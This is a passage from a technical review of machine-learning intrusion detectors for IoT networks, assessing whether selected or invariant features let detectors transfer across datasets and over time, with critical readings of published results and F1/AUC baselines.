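A simpler approach than IRM or invariant causal prediction is to rank the features in several datasets and keep those that most often rank high. Researchers have applied it to botnets of Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as cameras and thermostats, which attackers use to flood websites with traffic. It produces a short list of features that an operator can measure with little computation. But it selects features for their usefulness within each dataset, and a feature can be useful in all of them even if its relation to the label changes from one to another.

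### The universal features set

*Towards a Universal Features Set for IoT Botnet Attacks Detection* (2020) finds the ten best features in each of three botnet datasets using logistic regression, a classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values. It then keeps the six features that appear most often in the three lists.

| Feature | What it measures in a flow | Top-ten lists |
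|---|---|---|
| Packet length mean | Mean packet size, in both directions | 3 of 3 |
| Average packet size | Total bytes divided by the number of packets | 3 of 3 |
| Forward packet length mean | Mean size of packets from the machine that opened the connection | 2 of 3 |
| Minimum packet length | Smallest packet in either direction | 2 of 3 |
| Backward packet length minimum | Smallest packet sent in reply | 2 of 3 |
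| Down/up ratio | Traffic coming back relative to traffic going out | 2 of 3 |

These are plausible signs of a flood. A bot that sends the same packet thousands of times produces very uniform packet sizes, and an overwhelmed server sends little back. But the six features are partly redundant, since five describe packet size and the top two are nearly the same quantity.

Some of the overlap between the lists could also be chance. CICFlowMeter, a common program for measuring flows, computes about 80 features. If three lists of ten were drawn at random from those 80, about three features would appear in exactly two lists. These lists have four. A feature would rarely appear in all three random lists, so the agreement on mean packet size is better evidence.

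The paper reports strong detection results on all three datasets. As its conclusion acknowledges, each model was trained on 80% of one dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. No model was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, and every dataset used for testing had also been used to choose the features.

### Features that suffice and models that transfer

Such a test shows that the features are sufficient. Writing R_e for the error in dataset e, as before, it shows that

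for each dataset e, some classifier w_e has a low error R_e(w_e).

Each dataset can have a different classifier. A detector for a new network needs more than this:

one classifier w, trained on the old datasets, has a low error R_new(w).

A feature can rank first in two datasets without helping a classifier trained on one detect attacks in the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that benign packets average 500 bytes in both datasets. Attack packets average 60 bytes in the first, which contains one kind of flood, and 1,400 bytes in the second, which contains another. Packet size would rank first in both. A classifier trained on the first dataset might flag flows averaging less than 280 bytes, and one trained on the second might flag those above 950. Each would be perfect on its own data, but the first would miss every attack in the second dataset, because attack packets there are larger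 than benign ones.

Packet size can be misleading in real data too. In *IoTGeM*, Kostas, Just and Lones (2024) found that packet size alone separates one type of flood from benign traffic almost perfectly in the IoT-NID dataset. They attribute this to the dataset's simplicity and expect a classifier that relies on packet size to fail on other datasets, where packet sizes follow different patterns.

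Researchers don't always distinguish between repeating a method on several datasets and testing a trained detector on a new one. In a section on "cross-dataset generalization", Ahmad and Ahmed (2026), in *nCMD*, rank features by how far the average of each attack class lies from the benign average. They select features and train a neural network separately on each of four datasets. Their method has the best macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, on three of the four. This is evidence that the ranking procedure works on different datasets, but they never test a trained detector on a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

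*Towards an Explainable Universal Feature Set for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Alani and Miri, 2022) is a less clear case. Alani and Miri started with 37 features from the TON_IoT dataset, trained a random forest, removed the least important feature, and repeated this until performance was about to drop sharply. Six features remained: destination port, protocol, the connection's final state, packets sent by the source, and bytes sent in each direction. None of these is in the 2020 set, although dividing the source's bytes by its packets gives its mean packet size. A decision tree using the six features was 99.62% accurate on TON_IoT, compared with 99.89% using all 37, and took about 80% less time to train.

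Alani and Miri then report 99.63% and 99.61% accuracy on two other datasets. They say they loaded the trained model for these tests, but they also list a separate training time for each dataset, so they may have retrained it. Transfer with no loss would be surprising, because *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* found large drops in performance when it moved models between four IoT datasets, including TON_IoT. In a live test, their detector caught every packet of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which ones respond. But TON_IoT already contains 20,000 scanning records, and the paper gives no false positive rate for the live test.

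With a sufficient set of features, a detector can need less computation to run and less time to retrain once defenders have labelled examples of a new attack. But the sufficiency of those features isn't evidence that the detector would have caught the attack before then.

### Choosing features on three datasets and retraining on two others

Whether the selected features are sufficient is still worth testing on datasets that weren't used to select them. Golchin, Rafiee and Kundel ran such a test in *A Data-Driven Solution for Improving Transferability of Traffic Flow Feature Selection* (IFIP Networking 2024). They measured 88 features and removed 43, including network addresses and features that never vary. They scored the remaining 45 in each dataset with a random forest, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. The last two used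 a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They then added up the three scores, took the 25 best features in each of three datasets, and kept those that appeared in all three lists.

Five features passed: the largest packet in either direction, the mean packet size, the largest packet from the source, the number of replies carrying a SYN flag (which marks the opening of a connection), and the flow's duration. This is weak agreement, because three random lists of 25 features drawn from the same 45 would share nearly eight on average. The scores also measure only how useful a feature is, so the method would accept a feature whose high values indicated attacks in one dataset and normal traffic in another.

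Golchin and colleagues then trained new models on two datasets they had left out, using either these five features or the top five from a single selection dataset. They report average gains of up to 6.8% for random forests, 5.1% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a small neural network. The comparison is tougher if the five shared features have to beat the best of the three single-dataset sets each time:

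| Left-out dataset and model | Best single-dataset set, macro-F1 | Five shared features, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SlowDoS, random forest | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| SlowDoS, logistic regression | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| SlowDoS, neural network | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Botnet, random forest | 85.9% | 91.8% |
| Botnet, logistic regression | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| Botnet, neural network | 79.2% | 83.2% |

The shared features score highest in all six rows, by about a point or less on SlowDoS and by four to six points on Botnet. A developer would not know in advance which single dataset gives the best features, so combining several is also a reasonable way to avoid a bad choice. With random forests, the top five features from the worst selection dataset scored only 76.8% on SlowDoS and 70.4% on Botnet. Golchin and colleagues don't give results for all 45 features, so their comparison doesn't show whether selecting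 five is better than using them all.

The left-out datasets also contained no new kinds of attack. SlowDoS contains attacks that exhaust a web server through HTTP, and CICIDS2017, one of the selection datasets, already includes several of these. Another selection dataset, CTU-13, consists of botnet traffic. The experiment supports choosing features on several datasets when the operator can retrain the classifier, but every model was trained on labelled attacks from the dataset it was tested on.

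### Applying a trained detector to another dataset

Kostas and colleagues designed IoTGeM to test transfer without retraining. After removing obvious identifiers such as port numbers, they trained a model on each remaining feature alone. They tested each model by cross-validation within one recording session, on another session, and on separate validation data, usually from a different dataset. They kept a feature only if its model beat chance in at least two of the three tests, including the last.

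IoTGeM then uses a genetic algorithm to search for a good combination of the surviving features. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate combinations and scores each by training a model on it and measuring the model's F1 on the separate validation data. It forms new candidates by recombining and randomly altering the best ones. After 25 generations, it keeps the best combination found. The final test uses further data that influenced neither the features nor the model.

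This procedure favours trained models that work on other data, so it is closer to selecting for transfer than counting top-ten lists is. Kostas and colleagues applied it to two kinds of features. Flow features summarise a whole connection, while window features are updated with each packet, mostly using the last few packets between two machines. They trained eight types of model for each attack, and the table gives the best F1 of the eight in each case.

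| Attack | Window features, cross-validation | Window features, another dataset | Flow features, another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP flood | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| SYN flood | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| ACK flood | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.115 |
| UDP flood | 1.000 | 0.941 | 0.001 |
| Password guessing | 1.000 | 0.738 | 0.686 |
| ARP spoofing | 0.997 | 0.567 | 0.759 |

Each flood uses a different type of packet. ARP spoofing redirects a local network's traffic through the attacker's machine. For port scans, both kinds of features scored above 0.99 on another dataset.

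Flow features went through the same selection steps but failed on three of the four floods. Selection can only choose from the available features, and here the way researchers measured the traffic mattered more than the selection. Kostas and colleagues mainly blame features based on the time between packets, which depend heavily on the network. These timing features probably also explain why flow features did better on ARP spoofing, since changes in packet timing are the main sign of that attack.

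Taking the best of eight models also makes transfer look easier than it would be in practice. Naive Bayes, a method that treats features as independent within each class, scored highest on UDP floods from another dataset but had the lowest cross-validation score of the eight, at 0.669. Random forests scored 1.000 in cross-validation but 0.377 on the other dataset. A developer without labelled data from the new network would have had little reason to choose naive Bayes.

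Even this selection procedure kept some dataset shortcuts. The UDP flood detector relied partly on TCP features, because a TCP packet could not be part of a UDP flood and so had to be benign. Kostas and colleagues expect this clue to be much weaker on a network where most benign traffic also uses UDP.

The high scores show that a detector for one kind of flood or scan can work on another network without retraining. They do not show whether it can detect new categories of attack, because each detector looks for a single type and is nearly always tested on that same type. The main exception is password guessing, where the detectors were trained on attacks against Telnet, a remote login service, and tested on attacks against RTSP, which controls video streams. The random forest's F1 was 0.974 on another session of Telnet attacks and 0.317 on the RTSP attacks. Kostas and colleagues attribute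 the poor result to the different subtype of attack, not to a fault in the model. The network also changed, so the test cannot isolate the cause, but a detector for new attacks has to handle changes of subtype.

Two other detectors were trained and tested on the same network, but with different attack tools. Both tools search a network for devices to attack, and one belongs to the botnet Mirai. Each detector was trained on one tool's traffic and tested on the other's, and they reached F1 scores of 0.998 and 0.912. Some changes of tool therefore do little harm to detection, at least when the purpose and method of the attack stay nearly the same.

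### When a good explanation doesn't transfer

Selecting features that explain a model's decisions is a popular alternative. The SHAP method divides credit for a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. In *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kılıç and Şengül (2026) used SHAP to rank 80 features in models trained on CICIDS2017. They then tested the models, without retraining, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset from the same institute.

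A random forest using all 80 features had a macro-F1 of 0.127 over eight classes on the new dataset. Using only the 20 features with the highest SHAP scores raised it to 0.166, and removing port features from those 20 raised it to 0.208. XGBoost, another tree-based model, did not improve with feature selection, and its macro-F1 stayed between 0.114 and 0.119. These scores are very low. If 83% of the flows were benign, labeling every flow benign would give a macro-F1 of about 0.11 and an accuracy of 83%, close to the results with all the features.

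Kılıç and Şengül ranked features for the random forest using 400 flows and again using 10,000, and got the same 20 top features both times. But both samples came from CICIDS2017, so this doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on other datasets. One of their smaller feature sets contains the ten features that ranked high for both types of model, which is agreement between models, not between datasets. That set did no better than the random forest's top 20.

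Kılıç and Şengül merged the labels into broad families, such as denial of service, password guessing and web attacks, that largely match across the two datasets, so new categories of attack don't explain the failure. The tools and details of the attacks differed, as did the background traffic. Removing ports helped about as much as the SHAP selection had, which suggests that knowing how networks differ can be as useful as a feature ranking from one dataset.

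### A test with different attacks

The training and test attacks differ much more in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026). Atif and Ali trained XGBoost on a version of UNSW-NB15, which contains software exploits, malformed inputs and network probing, and tested it on a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains mostly floods and password guessing. Denial of service is the only attack type that appears in both, and even that matches only loosely.

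Before training, Atif and Ali looked for features that predicted the label suspiciously well on their own. One was time-to-live, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each step of the route. In UNSW-NB15, different machines had generated the attacks and the benign traffic, so the counter could identify the machine instead of the attack. They removed the suspect features in three stages:

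| Features removed | Features left | F1, same dataset | F1, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Also packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Also TCP window sizes and server flags | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The difference did not show up in performance on the original dataset. The result on the other dataset is the best evidence here that choosing features can help a trained detector find different attacks. But Atif and Ali chose the 29-feature set because it scored best on that same dataset, using its labels, and a defender facing an unknown attack could not choose features this way.

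The successful detector caught 87% of attacks but also flagged 27% of benign flows. If 1% of flows were attacks, about 97 of every 100 alarms would be false. The detector's feature set leaves out direct measures of packet length, the kind of feature that makes up most of the 2020 universal set. Atif and Ali never tested adding back packet sizes alone, so this doesn't prove that packet sizes are harmful, and they suggest that packet sizes carry some information that transfers.

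In the opposite direction, a detector trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with the same 29 features caught only 3.9% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15, with an F1 of 0.073. Atif and Ali suggest that the detector relied on high traffic volume, which quiet exploits and probes don't produce, but they didn't check this for individual attack types. If they are right, selecting features on more flood datasets would not solve the problem, because high volume would be a reliable sign of an attack in all of them.

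## Intrusion detectors tested on networks they were not trained on

Atif and Ali's detector worked when trained on one network and tested on another, but failed when the two were swapped. Larger tests from 2026 suggest that failure is the usual result. Many of the detectors tested did no better on a new dataset than a rule that flags all traffic, and some flagged benign traffic more often than attacks. Training on several datasets at once didn't solve the problem. Learning invariant features raised scores in two studies, but one method needed traffic from the new network, and the other study mostly tested new attacks on familiar networks.

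### Three ways of measuring the same traffic

Intrusion detectors usually work on features that a separate program computes from raw packets, and each program computes different features. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang compared three of these programs in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*. CICFlowMeter computes statistics about the packet sizes, timing and headers in each flow. Zeek interprets network protocols and logs each connection's duration, its size, and how it began and ended. Argus also records each connection, and its features include the number of connections a machine receives.

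They ran all three programs on the original recordings of four IoT datasets, which differ in both setting and attacks.

| Dataset | Setting | Malicious traffic |
|---|---|---|
| MedBIoT | Office network, 83 real and emulated devices | Three botnets (Mirai, Bashlite and Torii) spreading to new devices |
| CICIoT2023 | Smart home, 105 real devices | 33 attacks, including floods, password guessing and web attacks |
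| TON_IoT | Home and industrial devices, some of them virtual | Mostly denial of service and scanning |
| Edge-IIoTset | Industrial network, 13 sensors | 14 attacks |

Guerra-Manzanares and Huang used a random forest, XGBoost, a linear support vector machine and a k-nearest-neighbours model, which classifies a flow by a vote among the five most similar training flows. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other three. They removed IP addresses, ports and timestamps beforehand, kept the threshold at 0.5, and made no adjustments for the new dataset.

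When tested on the dataset they were trained on, models using Argus or CICFlowMeter features were about 90% accurate. With Zeek features, the random forest and XGBoost were nearly perfect, while the other two models stayed below 80%. On other datasets, average accuracy was close to 50% for almost every combination of feature extractor and model. The main problem was false alarms. The models flagged about half of all benign flows, and precision was very low even though recall was often high.

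An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing if half the test flows were attacks. The paper describes the test sets as balanced in one place, but elsewhere it says they kept their original class shares. The low precision suggests the latter, because flagging every flow in a balanced test set gives a precision of 50%. If the classes are unbalanced, a model can be 50% accurate and still separate them better than chance. For example, if 1% of flows are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them and flags half of all benign flows is about 50% accurate.

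Models trained on MedBIoT with Zeek features did relatively well on CICIoT2023, and TON_IoT was the best training dataset when paired with CICFlowMeter. But developers would find it hard to act on these results, because Guerra-Manzanares and Huang name Zeek as the worst program for transfer in one comparison and CICFlowMeter in another, although Argus gave the steadiest accuracy in both.

### Why a feature can stay important while the detector fails

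Guerra-Manzanares and Huang used SHAP to measure how much each feature influenced the k-nearest-neighbours model, both on its own dataset and on the others.

| Program | Feature | Importance, own dataset | Importance, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeek | Connection state | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Argus | Connection state | 0.115 | 0.176 |
| Argus | Connections received per machine | 0.205 | 0.097 |
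| CICFlowMeter | Initial TCP window size in replies | 0.175 | 0.130 |
| CICFlowMeter | Number of SYN flags | 0.149 | 0.084 |

Connection state records whether the other machine answered and how the connection ended. It was the most important Zeek feature on the dataset the model was trained on, and it was even more important on other datasets. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang take this as evidence that connection state carries over well between datasets, but the model that relied on it was close to 50% accurate on the other datasets.

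These scores average the size of a feature's effect on the model's output, ignoring the effect's direction and the true labels. Suppose a detector uses only connection state, starting from a score of 0.5, adding 0.3 if a connection went unanswered and subtracting 0.3 if it was answered. On the first network, half of all flows are unanswered scans and the rest are answered benign connections, so the detector classifies every flow correctly and the feature's importance is 0.3. On the second network, the attackers log in with stolen passwords, and benign devices keep calling a server that has been switched off. If half the connections still go unanswered, the importance is again 0.3, but every classification is wrong.

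A detector can also fail on a new network when its features still lead it to score attacks above benign flows. Suppose benign flows score 0.1 to 0.4 on the first network and attacks score 0.6 to 0.9. The second network has busier devices, so benign flows there score 0.55 to 0.7 and attacks score 0.8 to 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 now flags everything, although 0.75 would separate the two classes perfectly. The AUC is 1 on both networks. This kind of shift would produce the high recall and low precision that Guerra-Manzanares and Huang observed. They suggest recalibrating the threshold, but they report no AUC, so it's unclear how many of their detectors this could fix.

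### Comparison with a rule that flags everything

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich checked whether an important feature still indicated attacks in traffic from other networks. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, then tested them on Gotham, which contains traffic from 104 IoT devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed. To keep the models from memorising port numbers, they replaced each port with one of four broad categories, including "none".

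The most important feature for the decision tree was the absence of a destination port. The port was missing from 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but from only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Making the ports coarser had therefore still left the tree a shortcut, though a less precise one. Removing ports altogether may not be enough either. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues that excluded ports and IP addresses and still found that macro-F1 fell by up to 30 points between industrial datasets.

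All four models had an F1 of 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. With attacks at their natural frequency, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. These scores are easier to judge against a rule that flags everything. If a share p of the traffic is malicious, that rule has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Attacks make up 10.6% of the Gotham test data and 7.3% of the WUSTL data, so a rule that flags all traffic as an attack gets an F1 of 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL. Only two of the four models beat this rule on Gotham, and none did on WUSTL. The published scores imply that the decision tree flagged about 57% of both attacks and benign traffic on Gotham. On WUSTL, all four models flagged around 99% of benign traffic.

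Hakim and colleagues report that WUSTL looked easier than Gotham in a test with balanced classes but harder in the test with natural class proportions. This reversal probably reflects the share of attacks in each sample rather than how well the models transferred. The precision and recall they give for the "balanced" test imply that about 37% of the WUSTL sample was malicious but only about 10% of the Gotham sample, so flagging everything would have scored 0.54 on WUSTL and 0.19 on Gotham.

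The accuracy figures in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* also need to be compared with the share of attacks in the test data. Hossain and colleagues trained three models on either UNSW-NB15 or TON_IoT and tested them on the other, using the seven features that both datasets contain: duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets sent in each direction. Logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15 was 77.8% accurate on TON_IoT, compared with 38.1% for the random forest. However, the logistic regression flagged nearly every record as an attack. Its recall was 99.8%, and its accuracy was close to the share of TON_IoT records that were attacks, about 78%.

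The random forests did worse than that. The published scores imply that the forest trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged 38% of attacks and 62% of benign traffic in TON_IoT. The forest trained on TON_IoT flagged 53% of attacks and 84% of benign traffic in UNSW-NB15. Part of the drop from the same-dataset tests may come from using only seven features, since those tests used every available feature. But losing information should push a detector toward chance, not below it. A detector that flags benign traffic more often than attacks has learned a relation that is reversed on the new network.

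### Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth

Each of these detectors learned from one dataset, whereas domain generalisation calls for several. In *BRIDGE and TCH-Net*, Bhilwarawala, Rongmei and colleagues (2026) ran a held-out-dataset test on five datasets: CICIDS2017, CIC-IoT-2023, Bot-IoT, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. Their benchmark, BRIDGE, converts the datasets to a common set of 46 features. It treats two features as the same only if they measure the same quantity in the same way, and it fills in a zero for any feature a dataset lacks. CICIDS2017 has 93% of the 46 features, while N-BaIoT has only 15%.

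TCH-Net, the detector Bhilwarawala and colleagues built, is a neural network that examines 32 consecutive flows at a time. One part follows the order of the flows and another uses their averages. A third receives an embedding, a list of learned numbers, that represents the dataset and type of device the flows came from. With all five datasets in training, TCH-Net had an F1 of 0.83, ahead of twelve other models. When the researchers left one dataset at a time out of training, its average F1 was 0.56.

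| Dataset left out | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Bot-IoT | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.45 |

About 43% of the records in each dataset are attacks, so a classifier that flags every record would get an F1 of about 0.60. The average F1 on a held-out dataset is lower than that. Only the Edge-IIoTset score is clearly above 0.60, and the Bot-IoT result means little because its balanced sample contains just 38 records.

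TCH-Net had an F1 of 0.60 on CIC-IoT-2023 and N-BaIoT, and its predictions had zero correlation with the true labels on both, which together indicate that it flagged everything. On N-BaIoT, its AUC was 0.82, so it usually gave attacks higher scores than benign traffic, and a better threshold could have made it useful. But on CIC-IoT-2023, it gave benign traffic the higher score in about 86% of comparisons with attacks, so changing the threshold would not have made it useful.

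CICIDS2017 is even more extreme, with an AUC of 0.05. Bhilwarawala and colleagues attribute this largely to lost training data, since the dataset supplies about 28% of the training examples. But a shortage of data would explain an AUC near 0.5, not readily a detector that ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. The reversed ranking again suggests a pattern that reverses between datasets.

Bhilwarawala and colleagues also warn that the test puts TCH-Net at a disadvantage. The embedding for the omitted dataset receives no training, so it keeps its random starting values and feeds noise into the detector. They argue that the held-out scores are therefore a lower bound on what the design could achieve. The embedding is probably not the main cause of the failure, because five simpler networks without such an embedding also failed, with average F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.47.

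The AUC scores don't support their claim, based on F1, that TCH-Net generalises better than the five simpler networks. TCH-Net's average AUC was 0.45, and four of the five had a higher one. Its higher F1 may come mostly from flagging every record on some datasets, which gives a good F1 when 43% of records are attacks.

None of these networks was trained with an invariance penalty, so the results are for ordinary training. Bhilwarawala and colleagues name domain-adversarial training as one of the most promising next steps.

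### Invariance learned with traffic from the new network

Layeghy, Baktashmotlagh and Portmann (2022), in *DI-NIDS*, had already combined domain-adversarial training with anomaly detection. They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that share 43 features. They trained a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) on labelled flows from one dataset and unlabelled flows from the other. It learned to compress the 43 features into 10 that help to detect attacks but make it hard to tell the datasets apart. They then replaced DANN's classifier with a one-class support vector machine trained on the 10 features. The support vector machine learns a boundary around normal traffic and flags whatever falls outside it.

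A one-class detector suits new attacks because it can be trained without examples of them. But normal traffic on a new network may also fall outside the boundary it learned. Aligning the two networks is meant to prevent this.

Layeghy and colleagues tested each part of the system separately. The plain network in the table has the same structure as DANN, without the component that predicts which dataset the input came from.

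| Detector | F1, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to UNSW-NB15 | F1, UNSW-NB15 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, ordinary training | 3.1% | 30.8% |
| DANN | 17.3% | 61.9% |
| One-class method alone | 86.2% | 15.7% |
| DI-NIDS (both combined) | 85.8% | 93.3% |

The cleanest estimate of what invariance adds to ordinary training comes from comparing DANN with the plain network, where the gain was 14 points in one direction and 31 in the other. Adding alignment to the one-class method made no useful difference in the first direction but added 78 points in the second. Only the one-class method with alignment did well in both directions, and a developer could not have known beforehand which direction would need alignment.

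The paper does not report whether F1 was computed for attacks or for benign flows, and this affects how impressive the scores are. If it was computed for attacks, a detector that flagged everything would score only 8% on UNSW-NB15 and 21% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so DI-NIDS is a large improvement. If it was computed for benign flows, which make up 96% and 88% of the two datasets, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98% and 94%, slightly better than DI-NIDS on the first dataset and clearly better on the second.

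DI-NIDS is also a form of domain adaptation, since it learns from the new network's unlabelled traffic. In this experiment, that traffic included the attacks the detector later had to find. An operator can record local traffic before installing a detector, but the recording won't contain attacks that first appear later. A fairer test for new attacks would align the networks using only traffic from before the attack.

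### Invariance learned without it

Roy, Cody and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Domain-Invariant Representations in Multi-domain Latent Space*, developed a method that trains without data from the test domain. In their work, a domain is usually a type of attack. They train on some "source" attacks, add other types to make the training data more varied, and test on types they left out.

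Their network compresses each flow X into a representation Z, classifies the flow from Z, and also tries to reconstruct X from it. Training minimises

classification error + β · I(X; Z) + λ · reconstruction error

where I(X; Z) is the mutual information, a measure of how much Z reveals about X. They estimate it from the similarities between the flows in each training batch, as

I(X; Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − H(X, Z)

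where H is the entropy, which is higher when the flows in the batch are more varied. A large β forces the network to discard most details of the input. Roy and colleagues expect it to lose misleading correlations among features this way, and they got their best results with a large β and a small λ.

However, the penalty does not compare domains. It penalizes the model for every detail it keeps, while minimizing classification error preserves the details that help on the training data. A dataset shortcut also helps on the training data, so nothing in training specifically removes it. When Vuong and colleagues made a similar compression penalty strong, accuracy on images fell.

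Roy and colleagues' main test uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained on attacks from the denial-of-service tools Slowloris and GoldenEye, along with infiltration and botnet traffic. They left out a rare class with 525 examples, floods from the tool HOIC, and a slow HTTP attack. The table shows results for their method, the same network without the information penalty, and NSAE, a competing method that also trains on its own reconstructions.

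| Method | Rare class | HOIC | Slow HTTP | Benign, another day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, mixed attacks | 72.6% | 48.5% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| With penalty, mixed attacks | 79.0% | 89.3% | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| NSAE, source attacks only | 77.0% | 99.9% | 97.0% | 99.6% |

These figures are probably the share of each class that the detector classified correctly, although Roy and colleagues call them accuracies on test sets that are half benign. A detector that accepts over 98% of benign traffic would score about 50% on such a test even if it missed every attack, yet several detectors like this have entries close to 0% in their results. If so, the penalty improved detection of all three new attacks by 6 to 41 percentage points and raised the false positive rate from 17% to 20%.

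Although NSAE was trained on fewer types of attack than Roy and colleagues' method, it caught more of the two web attacks, with almost no false alarms. It missed nearly all infiltration traffic, which their method was trained on. Their method performed more evenly across all the attacks in the experiment, but these results don't show that it is better at detecting new ones.

The penalty did better in a second test, on traffic from home and medical IoT devices. Detection of web attacks rose from 29.0% without it to 75.9% with it, while NSAE reached at most 56.1%. The detector also flagged more benign traffic, up from 2.2% to 8.8%. All these gains may be overstated, because Roy and colleagues say they looked for the mix of training attacks that gave the best coverage of every group, including the left-out one.

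### New networks and new attacks

Most of these experiments change the network and the attacks at the same time. In Guerra-Manzanares and Huang's benchmark, a detector trained on MedBIoT, where the attacks are botnets spreading, is tested on floods and web attacks in other datasets. Layeghy and colleagues point out that even attacks with similar names in their two datasets are completely different. A low score on another dataset could therefore be due to the new network, the new attacks or both.

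The false positive rate depends only on benign traffic, so new attacks cannot raise it while the detector and its threshold stay fixed. If it rises, the benign traffic, its measurement or its labels must have changed. A fall in recall, however, could come from a change in the network or in the attacks.

New attacks cannot fully explain the failures, because the detectors also misclassified benign traffic. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang's detectors flagged about half of all benign flows on other networks. Hakim and colleagues' models flagged less than 1% of benign traffic on Edge-IIoTset but about 99% on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Some of that change comes from measurement rather than the network. The WUSTL data contain no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues set those four features to zero, which they acknowledge may have contributed to the collapse. BRIDGE sets far more missing features to zero. CICIDS2017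 also contains known labelling mistakes, and a correct prediction counts as an error wherever the label is wrong.

A few experiments change mainly one thing between training and testing. Roy and colleagues' test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 keeps the same network but changes the attack. Their method caught 79% to 89% of the attacks left out of training, but two of these closely resemble attacks it was trained on. HOIC floods web servers with requests, as GoldenEye does, and the slow HTTP attack ties up a server with unfinished requests, as Slowloris does. The result is better evidence that the method catches new tools for a familiar attack than that it catches new categories of attack.

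Changing the network can be enough to make a detector unreliable, even when the type of attack stays roughly the same, but it doesn't always. Kostas and colleagues' flood detectors transferred well. But Hakim and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which D'hooge and colleagues compared only two categories of attack across two datasets from company networks, and found that the classifiers did not work reliably on the unseen network.

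A cleaner experiment would run two groups of attacks on each of two networks and record everything with the same program. After training a classifier on one group of attacks on one network, the tester could change the attacks, the network, or both. None of the studies above makes all three comparisons.

The remedy depends on the cause. If benign traffic has changed, an operator can record some on the new network and use it to reset the threshold or align the features, without waiting for an attack. If the attacks have changed, the detector has to rely on what the new attacks share with the old ones, or on how much they differ from normal traffic.

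## Android malware detectors trained for stability over time

Android apps carry dates, so researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and test it on those of later years. The test then contains malware that appeared after training, both new families and new variants of old ones. Developers can also use time periods as training domains, looking for patterns that hold across apps from several months, as they might across traffic from several networks.

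In *TIF* (short for temporal invariant training framework), Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to June 2025. The dataset contains 308,637 benign apps and 48,707 malicious ones, where malicious means that more than four antivirus vendors flagged the app. The study covers only the natural evolution of malware, not attackers who adapt to a particular detector.

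### A definition of a feature that lasts

The definition applies to features that an app either has or lacks, such as a permission it requests or an Android function it calls. Let r(f, S) be the share of apps in a set S that have feature f. S₀ is the training set, S_t is the set of apps from a later period t, and S_t⁺ and S_t⁻ are the malicious and benign apps in that period. Feature f is temporally invariant if, in every period,

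|r(f, S_t) − r(f, S₀)| ≤ ε and |r(f, S_t⁺) − r(f, S_t⁻)| ≥ δ

The first condition requires the feature to stay about as common as it was in training. The second requires a lasting difference between malware and benign apps. The developer chooses the tolerance ε and the minimum difference δ.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with Airpush, a family of adware (software that forces advertisements on the user). Its 2014 version used a timer to show notifications every 24 hours. Android 8.0 later restricted background activity, so a newer version waits for system events and keeps the phone awake instead. Both versions, and another adware family called Hiddad, fetch advertisements over the internet and display them from a background service. Features that record these actions are therefore present in both versions and both families. But many harmless apps also connect to the internet and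 run in the background, so these features may not distinguish adware well.

The definition also allows a feature to change from a sign of malware into a sign of a benign app. Suppose that 10% of apps are malicious and that a feature occurs in 60% of malware and 20% of benign apps, or 24% of all apps. Later it occurs in no malware and 27% of benign apps. Its overall rate is still about 24%, and its rates in the two classes differ by 27 percentage points. With ε set to 1 point and δ to 25 points, the feature still meets the definition.

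Developers cannot apply the definition in advance because it refers to later periods, but Zheng and colleagues use it to diagnose problems with ordinary training. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a detector on 2014 apps and tracked the ten features that best separated malware from benign apps that year. The rates of these features stayed fairly steady through 2021, while the detector kept getting worse. They conclude that stable features were available but ordinary training relied too much on other features.

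### Twelve months as twelve domains

TIF does not remove any features. It changes how a neural network learns from them, starting by dividing the 2014 apps by month.

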